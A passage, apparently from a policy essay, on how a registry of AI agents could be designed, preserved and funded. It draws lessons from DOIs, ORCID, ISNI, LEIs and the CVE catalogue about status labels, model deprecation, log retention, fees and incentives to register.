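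The study shows that software gets worse service than people do. This matters more for AI identifiers than for DOIs, because software will do most of the lookups. A registry that tests its links only by clicking them in a browser could miss most of the failures its users experience.

### Articles without a second copy

Publishers seem to look after their records fairly well. Crossref reports that publishers have updated nearly 70 per cent of the records they registered in the past decade, although an update does not show that a record is correct today.

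Crossref's members have been less careful with the articles themselves. In *Digital Scholarly Journals Are Poorly Preserved*, Eve (2024) looked for archived copies of 7,438,037 works with DOIs. Eve found 58.38 per cent in at least one archive and 27.64 per cent in none, and excluded the rest for reasons such as being too recent or not being journal articles. Without the excluded works, the share with no archived copy is about 32 per cent. Almost 7,000 of Crossref's members, or 32.9 per cent, seemed to have no adequate preservation. Only 204 had demonstrably put more than three-quarters of their work in three or more archives.

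Eve searched only some archives and left out university repositories, so the true share without an archived copy is probably lower. Most of these articles are presumably still on their publishers' websites, but if a publisher closes, there may be no other copy. The DOI would still exist, and the server would keep sending readers to an address where the article is no longer available. The Digital Preservation Coalition's *Landmark report shows scholarly content at risk* also distinguishes preserving a link from preserving its destination.

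### The attack on the British Library

On 28 October 2023, staff at the British Library discovered that criminals had broken into its network, copied about 600 gigabytes of files, and encrypted or destroyed many of its servers. According to its report *Learning Lessons from the Cyber-Attack* (2024), the Library had safe copies of its digital collections and catalogue data but no working system to restore them to. Some of its old software would not run on secure modern equipment. A searchable catalogue came back on 15 January 2024, eleven weeks after the attack, and many other services took longer.

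The Library was also one of about 40 ISNI registration agencies and supplied some of ISNI's Quality Team. The ISSN International Centre's *The British Library launches its ISNI Portal* describes a website the Library had opened where people could register for an ISNI, search existing records and suggest corrections. This portal probably went down with the rest of the Library's website, but the Library's review does not list it among the affected services, so it is unclear how long any interruption lasted. By March 2026, the Library was giving an email address for ISNI enquiries.

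The damage to ISNI was limited because OCLC, not the Library, hosts the database (Book Industry Communication, 2017). Existing ISNIs did not depend on the Library's servers, and creators could still apply through other agencies. Corrections were more vulnerable because part of the team responsible for them worked at the Library, which had lost most of its systems. Book Industry Communication reports that several million ISNIs await the team's attention, so even a short interruption would have added to a long queue.

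A registry of AI agents should expect the same kind of attack. Drake's proposal to keep encrypted copies of the registry's data would protect the data, but the British Library also had copies, and they were not enough to restore its service. A registry also needs spare equipment and staff who have practised restoring the service on it.

### Issued, lapsed and retired

When something changes or ends, a registry can keep its identifier and change the status label. These are the main labels for an LEI. "Withdrawn" here means what the LEI system calls "annulled".

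| Label | Meaning | Does the company still exist? |
|---|---|---|
| Issued | The registration is up to date | Usually, but it may have closed since the last check |
| Lapsed | The company did not renew on time | Possibly |
| Retired | The company has stopped operating | No |
| Duplicate | The company has another LEI, which it should use | Usually |
| Withdrawn | The issuer should never have issued the LEI | Possibly not, if the application was fraudulent |

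None of these labels frees the code for another company.

"Lapsed" causes the most confusion, perhaps because a lapsed insurance policy no longer covers anything. In WatersTechnology's *Lapsed LEIs*, Stephan Wolf, then GLEIF's chief executive, explains that a lapsed LEI is still valid and that renewing it is not like getting a new one. He says the data attached to it is valid too, but that goes too far, because the data was correct when the issuer last checked it and the company may have moved or closed since. A bank can safely use a lapsed LEI to add up what one company owes it, but should check the address on the record before posting a legal notice there.

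Portugal's central bank has worked on distinguishing companies that have closed from those that have only let their LEIs lapse. Every legal entity resident in Portugal needs a national identification number, but only some need an LEI, and a company may stop renewing its LEI when its reporting duties change. In *How Banco de Portugal Strengthens LEI Data Quality at Scale*, Afonso (2026) explains that a lapsed LEI may belong to a company that is still operating, and an issued one to a company that has closed. Afonso considers wrongly retiring an LEI worse than failing to retire one, because an operating company that appears to have closed may be unable to trade.

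The bank's software therefore checks the national business register instead of treating a missed renewal as proof of closure. It tidies the names and numbers in the LEI records, compares them with the register and scores how well they match. Experts review the ambiguous cases. The bank then submits the confirmed closures to GLEIF in bulk as challenges, so someone outside the bank can check the evidence before the label changes.

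The bank found LEIs that were ready for retirement, and also many wrong identification numbers it was not looking for. Afonso calls the results measurable but gives no numbers, so we cannot tell how many lapsed Portuguese LEIs belong to closed companies. The method also depends on a complete national register, and AI agents have no equivalent.

If the bicycle company forgets to renew its LEI, the issuer can revoke the manager's vLEI credential even though the company is trading normally. If the issuer does so, the payment provider should refuse the purchasing agent's orders. This is reasonable, since the company can fix it by renewing. It would be much less reasonable for the registry to mark the agent as retired, because merchants would then conclude that nobody was running it.

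A false "active" label can do more harm for an agent than for a company. A thief who has copied a forgotten agent's key can place orders at once, while a closed company whose LEI is still marked "issued" mostly misleads people. An agent registry therefore needs a label such as "suspended" that it can apply within minutes on modest evidence and remove just as quickly. It should require the operator's confirmation or strong evidence before marking an agent as retired. It should also show separately whether the operator has renewed the agent's registration and whether the agent is still running.

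### Models that nobody can test

People can still read the accounts of a company that closed ten years ago, but once a laboratory withdraws a hosted model, outsiders have only its name and whatever they saved from it. Laboratories often withdraw models. Digital Matters' *AI Model Deadlines, November 30 to December 11* (2026) lists the end of Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and o3 in less than two weeks.

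The Japanese website oaoage, in *AI モデルの廃止・停止日の一覧（OpenAI・Claude・Gemini）* (2026), lists the dates when AI models are deprecated or shut down, taken from the laboratories' official pages. According to the list, Anthropic gave two months' notice on 30 September 2026 that the name claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929 would stop working. Google is keeping the name gemini-2.5-flash in service, but from 1 December it sends requests for that name to a newer model, gemini-3.5-flash-lite, and charges the newer model's price.

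Google's approach keeps customers' software from breaking. It is much worse for anyone who later wants to know how the old model behaved, because they can request that model by name and not realise that another one wrote the answers. A registry meant to keep identifiers persistent should favour the error message. A laboratory that wants to redirect its customers can include the new model's name in every answer.

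Digital Matters' *How to Pin AI Model Versions So Your CMS Plugins Keep Working* (2026) distinguishes an alias, which the laboratory can move to another model, from a pinned identifier, which refers to one particular version. The bicycle company could have avoided the surprise in April by pinning the March version, much as a scientist cites the DOI of a specific version. Pinning would have protected the company only until the laboratory retired that version.

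A laboratory can close a model to customers and still keep the weights. In November 2025, Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of every model it has released publicly, and of future models in significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview each model before retiring it and to keep a report with the weights. Claude Opus 3, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the whole process, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* (2026).

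The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models* reports that Anthropic usually shuts models down completely but made an exception for Opus 3, partly because it was popular. The company made no similar commitment for future models. Anthropic says its costs rise roughly in line with the number of models it offers. Storing weights is much cheaper than keeping computers ready to run them, which is why the pledge covers storage and not access.

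The pledge also lasts only as long as the company does. The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, suggests arranging for another custodian to hold the weights if Anthropic fails, until they are safe to release. Journals already use archives similarly, though Eve's figures show that many publishers don't, even when the files are small and contain no secrets. A custodian for model weights would be harder to find, because both the laboratory and the public would have to trust it with a valuable trade secret that a thief could misuse.

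Preserving a model's weights preserves only part of a hosted service. To reproduce what a customer saw in April, the laboratory would also need that month's filters, standing instructions and settings. A model version's record should therefore state whether customers can still use the version and, if not, who holds the weights and the configuration. It should also keep the hash of the weights, for checking any copy that turns up later.

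### Records of agents that ran for minutes

An agent that runs for only a few minutes, for instance to compare the prices of three chains, may cause a dispute that lasts for years. The right retention period depends on how long someone might need the record and has little to do with how long the agent ran. In England, for example, a merchant usually has six years to sue over an unpaid invoice, while a cardholder has about four months to dispute a payment.

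The EU's AI Act also sets different retention periods for different records of high-risk systems. Once the rules apply, companies that use these systems will have to keep automatic logs for at least six months, while providers will have to keep technical documentation for ten years after putting a system on the market. Someone investigating an accident a year later could find a full description of the system but no log of what it did.

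Storage is not the main obstacle. If 3.1 million companies each ran ten agents, and each agent started a new instance 250 times a year, a registry would gain about 7.75 billion instance records annually, roughly 20 times the number of existing DOIs. At one kilobyte each, they would take up less than eight terabytes and fit on a single large disk. These records also need little maintenance, because an instance that has ended no longer changes.

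Privacy is a better reason to delete them. A central list of every session would reveal when each company was buying, and it would reveal far more about a private person who used an agent. The registry could keep a small permanent entry for each agent, with its identifier, its operator's registration number, its dates, final status and any successor. The operator would keep the detailed logs for six years, or for about four months if the agent belonged to a private person and nobody had complained.

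This leaves the evidence with the party that has most reason to alter it. To make changes detectable, the operator's software could hash each day's log and send the hash to the registry that evening. The registry would learn nothing about the log's contents, but an investigator could later check whether the log had changed. If the operator claimed that it had never kept a log, the stored hash would be good evidence that it had. The hash would not reveal changes made before the software computed it, but few people would falsify the record of an order on the same day, before anyone had questioned it.

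### An investigator two years later

Suppose the bicycle company never paid for the forty boxes of inner tubes and switched off its purchasing agent in December. Two years later the parts merchant goes out of business, and an investigator starts collecting its old debts. The order carries two identifiers, one for the agent and one for the instance that ran that morning.

The agent's identifier leads to a short entry with the label "retired", a date in December and the company's registration number. Because the registry never reuses a string, the investigator can be sure that the entry doesn't belong to another firm's agent. The company's LEI has lapsed, and the address on its record is out of date. The business register shows that the company is still trading under a new name and at a new address, so the investigator sends it the bill. For most debts the search would end there, and nobody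 would need to know which model was running.

The company replies that the laboratory should pay, because the mistake began with the April update. The investigator needs the instance's record, which shows the model version and the service configuration. If the record hasn't survived, the investigator has to ask the company for its log and compare it with the hash from that day, which won't settle the matter if the log gives only the product name.

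The log might name the April version, which the laboratory has since retired. If the laboratory redirects the old name to a newer model, the investigator could rerun the order, see the newer model read the pack size correctly and wrongly conclude that the company was to blame. A fair test needs the old weights. The laboratory would have to give the March and April versions the same instructions, stock list and catalogue page, perhaps a hundred times each. If the March version ordered boxes in two runs and the April version did so in forty, the company would have a strong case.

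The laboratory has little reason to help, since it might have to pay. A promise like Anthropic's would ensure that the weights still existed but would not oblige the laboratory to run them for an outsider. The investigator might therefore need a court order and an independent expert to supervise the test. If the laboratory has deleted the weights, no court can order the test. The best remaining evidence may then be any similar complaints that other merchants added to the model version's record that April.

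## Who pays for a registry

Two years after the order for forty boxes, the investigator can look up the purchasing agent only because someone has stored and protected its record. The investigator pays nothing for the lookup, and neither did the merchant who accepted the order. Lookup has to be free, or close to it, because merchants will skip a check that costs them more than it seems to save. But when anyone can use a service for free, everyone has a reason to let others fund it.

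A registry can charge people who register, since it can refuse to give them an identifier. Charging everyone who looks up an identifier would drive many of them away, but providing free lookups costs the registry money. Crossref, a DOI agency, expected to spend about US$2 million on Amazon's cloud computing in 2026, according to its *Highlights of a very busy year*. That is about 14 per cent of the revenue it expected for the year. Most of the cost comes from the free public interface that other people's software uses to read Crossref's records.

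### Fees at the four registries

Crossref charges its members an annual fee, which for years ran from $275 for the smallest publishers to $50,000 for the largest, and a one-time fee for each record, such as $1 for a recent journal article. Updating a record is free, so a publisher that moves its website has no financial reason to leave the old addresses in place. The drawback is that Crossref has to keep each record indefinitely but collects the record fee only once, so fees for this year's articles help to pay for the upkeep of older records.

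The arrangement has worked well enough for Crossref to cut its prices. In January 2026 it introduced a $200 fee for members whose publishing revenue and expenses are both under $1,000 a year. According to Crossref's *Changing fees to increase equity and reduce complexity*, this would reduce its revenue by between $174,000 and $348,000, or at most about 2.5 per cent. Crossref's *Fee update* announces a larger change for January 2027, when Crossref will lower most registration fees and drop those for older records. Registration fees bring in around 60 per cent of its revenue.

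Crossref (2026) explains that its surpluses had exceeded what it needed. It holds an operating reserve of a year's expenses and is spending $4.9 million of its surplus over three years to rebuild its ageing software. It can afford both for now, but its 2026 budget had revenue growing by 2 per cent and expenses by 16 per cent, which can't continue for many years.

ORCID charges researchers nothing, and its bylaws let it change that only if a majority of its member organisations agree. The members pay instead, and in return they get better access to ORCID's services, the ability to add items to researchers' records with permission, and a vote. If a member pays late, ORCID can freeze its access, but whatever the member has already added stays on the researchers' records. More than 97 per cent of members renew each year, and ORCID uses about a quarter of its resources to recruit and support members.

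ORCID (2024) reports that it first broke even in 2019, nine years after it was formed, and that it relied until then on loans from early members and grants from charitable foundations. It describes finding a fair and sustainable business model as perhaps the hardest-won achievement of its first decade.

Companies pay for an LEI every year. LEI.direct's *Price list Legal Entity Identifier (LEI)* (2025) lists a renewal price of €59 before tax in most countries and between €50 and €89 for a new LEI. Part of each payment goes to GLEIF. The Polish issuer KDPW charges 261 złoty a year, of which 41 złoty, about 16 per cent, goes to GLEIF. The issuer keeps the rest for checking documents and maintaining the record.

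These prices have fallen a lot. Finextra reported an annual fee of $200 in the system's early years. GLEIF's share began at $20, and GLEIF's *Payments* (2025) sets it at $11, down from $17 before 2019. Competition between issuers probably helped, and so did growth, which spread GLEIF's costs over more companies.

Issuers are supposed to charge only enough to recover their costs, as LuxCSD (2019), a Luxembourg issuer, tells its customers. The rule still lets them charge more than they spend directly. Under GLEIF's *Accreditation Verification* (2025), an issuer calculates its costs by adding 100 per cent to most of its direct spending, to cover overheads, and 25 per cent to services it buys from outside. An issuer that spends €60 on its own staff and €40 on a contractor can therefore count €170 of costs.

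GLEIF itself made a net loss of $0.4 million in 2025, down from $1.1 million in 2024, according to its *Annual Report 2025*. Its fee revenue rose 15 per cent to $18.6 million. Over the two years, its capital fell from $13.0 million to $11.4 million, leaving enough to cover about seven months of expenses. This is not an emergency, since the losses are shrinking. But GLEIF earned only about $6.40 for each LEI active at the end of 2025, compared with its standard $11, partly because it collects nothing for lapsed LEIs and gives bulk discounts.

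Organisations bear most of the cost of ISNI. Its members and registration agencies pay annual fees to its international agency, and each registration agency decides whether to charge the creators who apply through it. This makes sense because a collecting society that pays royalties to the wrong Richard Holmes has an expensive mistake to correct, while an author may not know they have an ISNI.

### Tests for a registry's finances

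In 2015 a blog post proposed rules for organisations that run shared services for researchers, now called the Principles of Open Scholarly Infrastructure (POSI). Crossref counts 20 principles in the current version and nearly 30 organisations that have adopted them. Several concern money, and they would apply just as well to a registry of AI agents:

- **Grants.** An organisation should use temporary money only for temporary work. It can build a new search tool with a three-year grant, but should pay for its daily lookups from income that recurs.
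- **Surplus and reserves.** It should earn somewhat more than it spends, and keep a separate fund large enough to pay for an orderly closure, a handover or a major shock.
- **Services, not data.** It can charge for membership, support or guaranteed speed, but the records should belong to the community.
- **A living will.** It should publish a plan for what would happen to the service and its assets if it had to close.

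ORCID assessed itself against an earlier version of the principles in 2024 and declined to adopt them formally, mainly because it disagreed with the wording of some. It gave itself the top mark on 12 of the 16. (Its summary gives 11 of 15, apparently because it combines two of them.) It passes the tests on grants, surpluses and charging for services, and its long-term reserve is two-thirds of a year's budget. ORCID warns against saving too much, because that ties up members' money and tempts an organisation to find new uses for it.

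ORCID rates itself only partly compliant on the living will, because it has neither published a plan nor found a successor. It also gives itself a middling mark for open software. Anyone can download the registry's code, but not the test data or some of the administrative tools, so rebuilding the service from the code alone would be very difficult. A successor with only the public records would also lack the email addresses and passwords that show which researcher controls which iD.

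ORCID got its two lowest marks because it has not promised to refrain from enforcing patents and has no formal incentive to complete its mission and close. The missing incentive seems harmless, because a registry that promises permanent identifiers should not reward its staff for shutting it down.

The missing plan for closure is more serious, though ORCID has a fair defence. It looked through the other adopters' assessments and found no published living will. It doubts that an organisation can write one alone, since the details depend on who takes over, and argues that a good reserve gives it time to find someone. Two-thirds of its annual budget would keep ORCID running for about eight months, which is probably long enough to move a list of researchers. A registry that payment providers use to check which agents' credentials have been revoked can't pause for even a weekend, so it would need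 to name a successor in advance and rehearse the handover.

### One government contract

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue shows what can happen when a registry has one payer. Since 1999 it has numbered publicly known software security flaws, so that a company's engineers, its software suppliers and government agencies issuing warnings can all refer to the same flaw. Hundreds of organisations around the world assign the numbers. MITRE, an American non-profit, runs the catalogue under a contract funded by the US government's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

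A letter from MITRE to the catalogue's board, made public on 15 April 2025, warned that the contract would expire the next day and that the service might deteriorate. Old records would have stayed online, but MITRE could not promise to keep adding new ones. A catalogue of security flaws loses much of its value within days without new entries, and the numbering organisations had no other central list to submit records to.

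CISA extended the contract at the last moment, for eleven months. It later said the problem had been contract administration, not a lack of money. That may well be true, but it is not very reassuring, because a late renewal can shut down a registry as easily as a budget cut can.

Within a day of the scare, members of the catalogue's board announced a CVE Foundation, intended to end the programme's dependence on one government. In May 2025 the European Union opened its own vulnerability database, which it had been preparing since before the scare. The extension ran out in March 2026, but CISA kept funding the programme and it did not shut down.

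Government money let the catalogue charge nothing to register a flaw or look one up, without first building a paying membership as ORCID did. A registry of AI agents could reasonably take money from several governments, particularly for investigations and for users who can't pay. But if one government supplied all of it, merchants in every other country would depend on that government's budget. A scare like the one in 2025 would then encourage them to build rival lists, and an agent blocked on one list might be accepted on another.

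### The price of a million agents

If a registry charged for each of one million agents as the LEI system charges for each company, the total fees would depend heavily on which LEI price it used.

| Price copied | Per agent, per year | One million agents |
|---|---|---|
| LEI.direct's renewal price | €59 | €59 million |
| GLEIF's standard share | $11 | $11 million |
| GLEIF's bulk rate, up to 10,000 LEIs | $5 | $5 million |
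| GLEIF's bulk rate, 500,001 to 1,000,000 LEIs | $1 | $1 million |

The bulk rates apply when an approved partner, typically a bank, collects and checks its customers' details for an LEI issuer. The rate depends on how many LEIs come through that partnership and applies to all of them. A partnership with a million LEIs therefore costs $1 million a year, at $1 each, while a slightly larger one costs about $500,000 because the rate drops again to 50 cents.

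Most of the €59 pays for a person or program to check a company against official records. The bicycle company needs that check only once, however many agents it runs, so charging €59 per agent would bill it repeatedly for the same work. The lower rows are a better guide to the cost of adding an agent to a company the registry has already checked.

Even a low fee for each agent would reward companies for putting many agents under one identifier. At LEI.direct's price of €59 a year, the bicycle company would pay €118 for its two agents, which it could afford but might resent. A company with five hundred agents would pay €29,500, or €59 if they all shared one identifier. If they did, merchants could no longer tell which agent had misread the pack size.

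An annual fee also suits long-running agents better than short-lived ones. GLEIF expects agents to work in groups, often with limited lifespans, and to need new credentials at short notice. Its own billing would miss many of them, because it charges issuers for the LEIs that are active on the last day of each quarter. It would not charge for an agent that started on 2 April and finished on 28 June. If a company lets its LEI lapse and later renews it, GLEIF can charge the issuer for up to three years of missed quarters. An agent's operator could avoid such arrears by registering a new agent instead.

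Small fees are also expensive to collect. Crossref describes members sending $275 of which only $255 arrives through the banks. When it wrote its 2025 report, it had issued 14,833 invoices that year and handled 20,723 billing enquiries, many about the new $200 fee. A registry that sent a million $5 invoices could spend much of the money answering questions about them.

### Operators, laboratories or merchants

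It is better to start with what the registry would cost. Crossref expected revenue of $14.2 million in 2025, and GLEIF spent about $19.2 million. Staff account for roughly 60 per cent of GLEIF's spending and two-thirds of Crossref's, so the total depends more on how many disputes and applications they handle than on how many records the registry stores. Suppose the agent registry needs $15 million a year and its million agents belong to 100,000 operators with ten each.

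If operators paid for everything, the average bill would be $150. The registry could charge larger operators more, as Crossref does. If 95,000 small operators paid $50 each, the other 5,000 would pay an average of $2,050. Each operator would get one invoice regardless of how many agents it ran, so it would save nothing by hiding some of them. The registry could let private individuals register for free. But an operator gains little from registering until merchants ask for identifiers, and most won't in the first few years.

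Laboratories would be much easier to bill. Five large ones could cover the cost by paying $3 million each. They also create some of the need for a registry when they change a model without changing its name. But the registry can't charge a laboratory for an agent that runs on freely downloaded weights, so the paying laboratories would subsidise their competitors' users. Paying would also give the laboratories an obvious claim to a say in the rules.

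Merchants and payment providers benefit most directly, because the registry helps them avoid losses. The natural way to charge them is a small fee for each lookup, but nobody can predict how large it would have to be. GLEIF cites figures for x402, a protocol that lets programs pay each other small sums. The blockchain Base reported about 3.1 million x402 payments in the 30 days to 29 May 2026, with an average value of 39 cents. If each payment needed one lookup, raising $15 million a year would require a fee of about 40 cents, more than the average payment. A broader count of x402 gives 72 to 75 million payments over a comparable period, which would reduce the fee to less than 2 cents.

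GLEIF also imagines a million research agents that each make ten thousand tiny payments a day. That would be ten billion lookups daily, and a fee of about 0.0004 cents per lookup would cover the registry's whole budget. The fee would hardly matter at that scale, but GLEIF estimates that the computing needed to verify the agents' credentials could cost as much as the payments themselves, and whoever runs the checks would have to pay for it. A registry can't budget for salaries when its fee might be 40 cents or almost nothing. Any noticeable fee would also lead some merchants to skip the check, most likely on small orders, and fraudsters could then target those orders.

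Crossref has a better way to charge heavy users. Anyone can query its records for free, but organisations that want more predictable service can subscribe to a separate group of servers for between $550 and $44,000 a year, depending on the organisation's size. A project in Crossref's fee review would probably raise these prices to reflect how much its data is now worth. If an agent registry charged this way, a payment provider that checks thousands of agents an hour would be willing to pay for a guaranteed response and an up-to-date list of revoked credentials, while a parts merchant with six orders a day could keep using the free service.

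A mixed bill might look like this:

| Payer | Number | Average annual fee | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment providers and other heavy users | 100 | $44,000 | $4.4 million |
| Operators | 100,000 | $70 | $7.0 million |
| Laboratories | 5 | $720,000 | $3.6 million |
| All payers | | | $15.0 million |

The laboratories' share would pay for the records of model versions, which only the laboratories can supply. The numbers of payers are guesses, and the registry would have to adjust the fees as it learned how many payers each group had. But each group would pay for something it uses, and the registry could keep operating if any one group paid less than expected.

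### Whether the largest payers would steer it

Critics of such a scheme could reasonably object that the laboratories would end up in charge regardless of the fee table. A few rich companies could offer to cover any shortfall, and the registry would come to rely on them. Even without a threat from a laboratory, staff would hesitate to record that its April update had made two hundred agents misread pack sizes.

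Crossref gets some protection from funder pressure because much of its revenue comes from many small members. Its smallest members, who paid $275 a year each plus registration fees, were due to contribute $5.8 million in 2025, or about 41 per cent of revenue, while the largest contributed $5 million. Thousands of small publishers are unlikely to agree on a secret demand, and Crossref would lose little revenue if any one of them left.

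This is only partly reassuring, because the largest tier still supplies about 35 per cent. Each member in that tier pays at least $50,000, so at most 100 of Crossref's roughly 23,600 members can be in it. Crossref says that most of its revenue comes from its largest and smallest members. Agent operators might also be less willing to pay than small publishers, because a journal without DOIs looks unprofessional, while a repair shop may see an agent identifier as one more annual charge.

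A payer's influence over a registry depends partly on how long the registry could operate without that payer's money. If all of Crossref's largest members left, its reserve could replace their fees for nearly three years. Under the mixed bill, the five laboratories would supply 24 per cent of revenue, and a reserve of one year's expenses could replace that for about four years. If the laboratories paid for everything, the same reserve would last one year. The registry should therefore cap the share of revenue it accepts from any one company, even in a year when money is short.

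A payer's power over a registry also depends on whose money it is paying. GLEIF receives about 40 per cent of its fee revenue from four European issuers. The risk from this concentration is reduced because the issuers collect that money from a very large number of companies, which can move their LEIs elsewhere. GLEIF can also suspend an issuer that is three months late in paying. A laboratory that collected a small registry fee from its customers and passed it on would have less power than one that paid from its own budget, provided that the customers could pay the registry directly if the laboratory stopped.

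The laboratories influence the registry more through the information they report than through the money they pay. A laboratory that stopped reporting its model versions would harm the registry more than one that withheld $720,000, because no other payer could replace the information. Spreading the fees would not solve this problem, so the duty to report would have to come from contracts with customers or from law.

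The risk of capture is greatest at the beginning, when there are few operators to charge. If the registry cost $15 million a year from the start and took as long as ORCID to break even, with the shortfall shrinking evenly, it would need nearly $70 million beyond what it earned in fees. A smaller registry would need less, but the laboratories would still be the obvious source. ORCID's early members lent it money, and GLEIF borrowed part of its starting funds from its issuers, at $10 per LEI to be repaid with interest, according to A-Team Insight's *LEI Foundation Fixes Fees to be Paid by LOUs*. Similar loans would suit the laboratories, if the contract fixed the repayments in advance and gave the lenders no extra votes. The registry's obligation would end once it repaid the loans, whereas a laboratory that gave annual grants could decide each year whether to continue.

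## Why anyone registers

Loans could pay a registry's staff in its first years, but they would not give the bicycle company a reason to register its purchasing agent. The agent already orders inner tubes without an identifier. To get one, the company would have to fill in a form, keep the answers up to date and let merchants add complaints to the record, even though the merchants would get most of the benefit.

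Companies and researchers were often reluctant to adopt the older identifiers too, but three kinds of incentive led them to register. Under a legal mandate, the state bars anyone without the identifier from some activity. Gatekeepers, such as journals and funders, require the identifier from anyone who wants something they control. A direct benefit comes from the identifier itself, even if nobody requires it. An incentive that gets people to register may still do little to make them keep their records up to date.

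### The rush before January 2018

The EU's MiFID II rules on securities trading took effect on 3 January 2018. From then on, an investment firm was supposed to have an LEI from each corporate client before carrying out a trade it had to report to regulators. GLEIF's monthly counts show the effect.

| Month | New LEIs | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| January 2017 | 5,601 | 181 |
| October 2017 | 105,525 | 3,404 |
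| November 2017 | 118,195 | 3,940 |
| December 2017 | 163,059 | 5,260 |
| January 2018 | 95,820 | 3,091 |
| February 2018 | 39,963 | 1,427 |
| March 2018 | 31,570 | 1,018 |

On the busiest days of December, issuers created more than 10,000 LEIs. (A-Team Insight's *An Update on the LEI* places that pace in January, but the monthly totals don't support that date.) There were 953,000 active LEIs at the end of 2017, compared with GLEIF's forecast of 710,000. By spring 2019 the pace had fallen to about 600 a day, still more than three times the rate of January 2017.

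Many clients waited too long to register. In December 2017 ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, learnt that some firms would not have all their clients' LEIs in time. For six months it let firms serve a client without an LEI if they first collected the documents to apply for one on the client's behalf. ESMA's *MiFID II temporary period for LEIs to end in July 2018* (2018) confirmed that this relief would end because coverage had risen significantly. Latecomers using the six months would explain the high number of registrations in early 2018 more simply than GLEIF's suggestion that businesses might be coming to appreciate the LEI's efficiency. The monthly total fell by two-thirds between January and March.

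The mandate worked through gatekeepers such as banks, which EU regulators supervise. Regulators don't supervise a furniture maker that occasionally buys protection against a fall in the dollar, but it got an LEI because its bank would otherwise have had to turn it away.

Rules that only invited companies to use the LEI achieved much less. The Financial Stability Board's *Thematic Review on Implementation of the Legal Entity Identifier* (2019) counted 101 rules that mentioned the LEI, 49 of which required some or all of the companies they covered to have one. It concluded that compulsory rules had driven adoption. Even so, only 2 to 7 per cent of eligible entities in Canada, the EU and the United States had an LEI, and fewer than 0.1 per cent in Brazil, Indonesia, Mexico, Russia and Turkey. The review concluded that these rates were too low for voluntary registration to take over. Many in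 the private sector told the Board that regulators and large banks got most of the benefit, while smaller companies paid the fees and got little in return.

Organizations register for LEIs partly because of regulation and partly because of issuers' efforts. In the second quarter of 2026, issuers created about 1,000 LEIs a day. GLEIF attributes the fast growth in India, Latvia and Lithuania mainly to regulation, and the fast growth in Brazil and the United Arab Emirates mainly to the efforts of local issuers.

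### Journals, publishers and copyright societies

Researchers mostly encounter ORCID when a publisher or funder asks for an iD. Paul lists Elsevier, Springer Nature, Wiley, and Taylor & Francis among the publishers that collect iDs when authors submit a manuscript. Funders such as the US National Institutes of Health and Britain's Wellcome Trust require or strongly encourage iDs in grant applications. Paul also cites a 2022 study of 26 German research institutions, where adoption ranged from 41 to 89 per cent, depending on each institution's policies and whether its personnel system included ORCID. German researchers submit to many of the same journals, so pressure from journals alone probably can't explain such a wide range, although requirements for iDs also vary by discipline.

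Journals that ask for an ORCID iD do not usually check whether the record contains anything, which helps explain why so many records are empty. A record that its owner has abandoned stays current only if publishers and universities add to it.

A publisher that registers its articles with Crossref gains readers who follow links from other publishers' reference lists. In return, Crossref requires members to link their own references. Citation databases also match articles by DOI, which gives publishers another reason to register. But Paul puts DOI coverage at only 54.6 per cent among "diamond" journals, which charge neither readers nor authors and often have little money or staff.

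Organisations that benefit from ISNIs do much of the registering. A copyright society needs to know which musician to pay, and it already holds the names. NISO's *WIPO Joins ISNI as a New Registration Agency* (2024) describes a plan to build ISNI into software that the World Intellectual Property Organization provides to nearly 60 such societies, so that they can assign ISNIs directly to their members. YouTube already requests ISNIs for musicians, so a singer can have one without having heard of it. AI laboratories could register model versions for their customers in the same way. Registering agents for customers would be harder, because only the company using an agent knows who can switch it off outside working hours.

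### How many companies renew

A company must renew its LEI every year by confirming its name, address and parent and paying a fee. The issuer checks what it can against official sources. If the company misses the renewal date, the issuer marks the LEI "lapsed", meaning overdue but still valid. *The Power of Transparency* (Wolf, 2017) explained that issuers could impose no further penalty.

In the second quarter of 2026, companies renewed 57.1 per cent of the LEIs that were due, down from 66.3 per cent in early 2018. Roland (2022) reported in *Global LEI's success hinges on goosing firms' 'limited' adoption, falling renewal rates* that GLEIF's risk committee had named a fall below 70 per cent as one of the organisation's highest risks. The rate has since fallen well below that level. The table compares the Financial Stability Board's renewal rates with GLEIF's latest.

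| Jurisdiction | January 2019 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 92% | 89.8% |
| India | 93% | 78.5% |
| Germany | 76% | 74.4% |
| Russia | 53% | 28.6% |
| China | 57% | 2.2% |

97.8 per cent of China's LEIs had lapsed. LEI Worldwide's *LEI renewal* (2026) reports 1,159,878 lapsed LEIs globally in April, up from about 720,000 in early 2022.

### Whether a lapse has consequences

LEI Worldwide, which sells renewals, argues that companies renew where regulators penalize lapses. India is its main example. Under the Reserve Bank of India's rules for larger borrowers, a company that fails to get an LEI can't get new credit or have an existing loan renewed or increased.

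Europe provides a better test, because the same regulators treated two groups differently. According to the Financial Stability Board, about 350,000 parties to derivatives contracts had to renew their LEIs, and fewer than 1 per cent of the LEIs in derivatives reports had lapsed. Under MiFID II, however, investment firms had to renew their own LEIs but did not have to make sure that their clients renewed theirs. A-Team Insight blames many lapses on this gap. The 1 per cent figure somewhat understates lapses among derivatives users, since a company that stops trading derivatives can let its LEI lapse and will no longer appear in the reports. But stopping renewal at that point is what one would expect if companies renew for as long as they need to.

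A regulator can specify whose lapsed LEI has consequences. According to a guide to British derivatives reporting on the legal website Mondaq, a new report fails if the company responsible for it has a lapsed LEI, but can still pass if only the firm submitting it on the company's behalf does.

China fits the theory too. In December 2020 the People's Bank of China announced a plan to expand use of the LEI in *PBC, CBIRC, CSRC and SAFE Jointly Release the Roadmap* (2020). GLEIF reported that the target was to go from 37,000 active LEIs to at least 100,000 by the end of 2022. China met the target, according to *2022*, a review of the year by an LEI seller. But by mid-2026 China had only about 101,000 LEIs, and almost all of them had lapsed. Chinese companies could get an LEI for free in 2019, so if that is still true, they are not letting them lapse to save money. LEI Worldwide suspects there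 was a single wave of registrations with nothing to sustain it. A target for the number of LEIs issued gives officials no reason to care whether companies renew them a year later.

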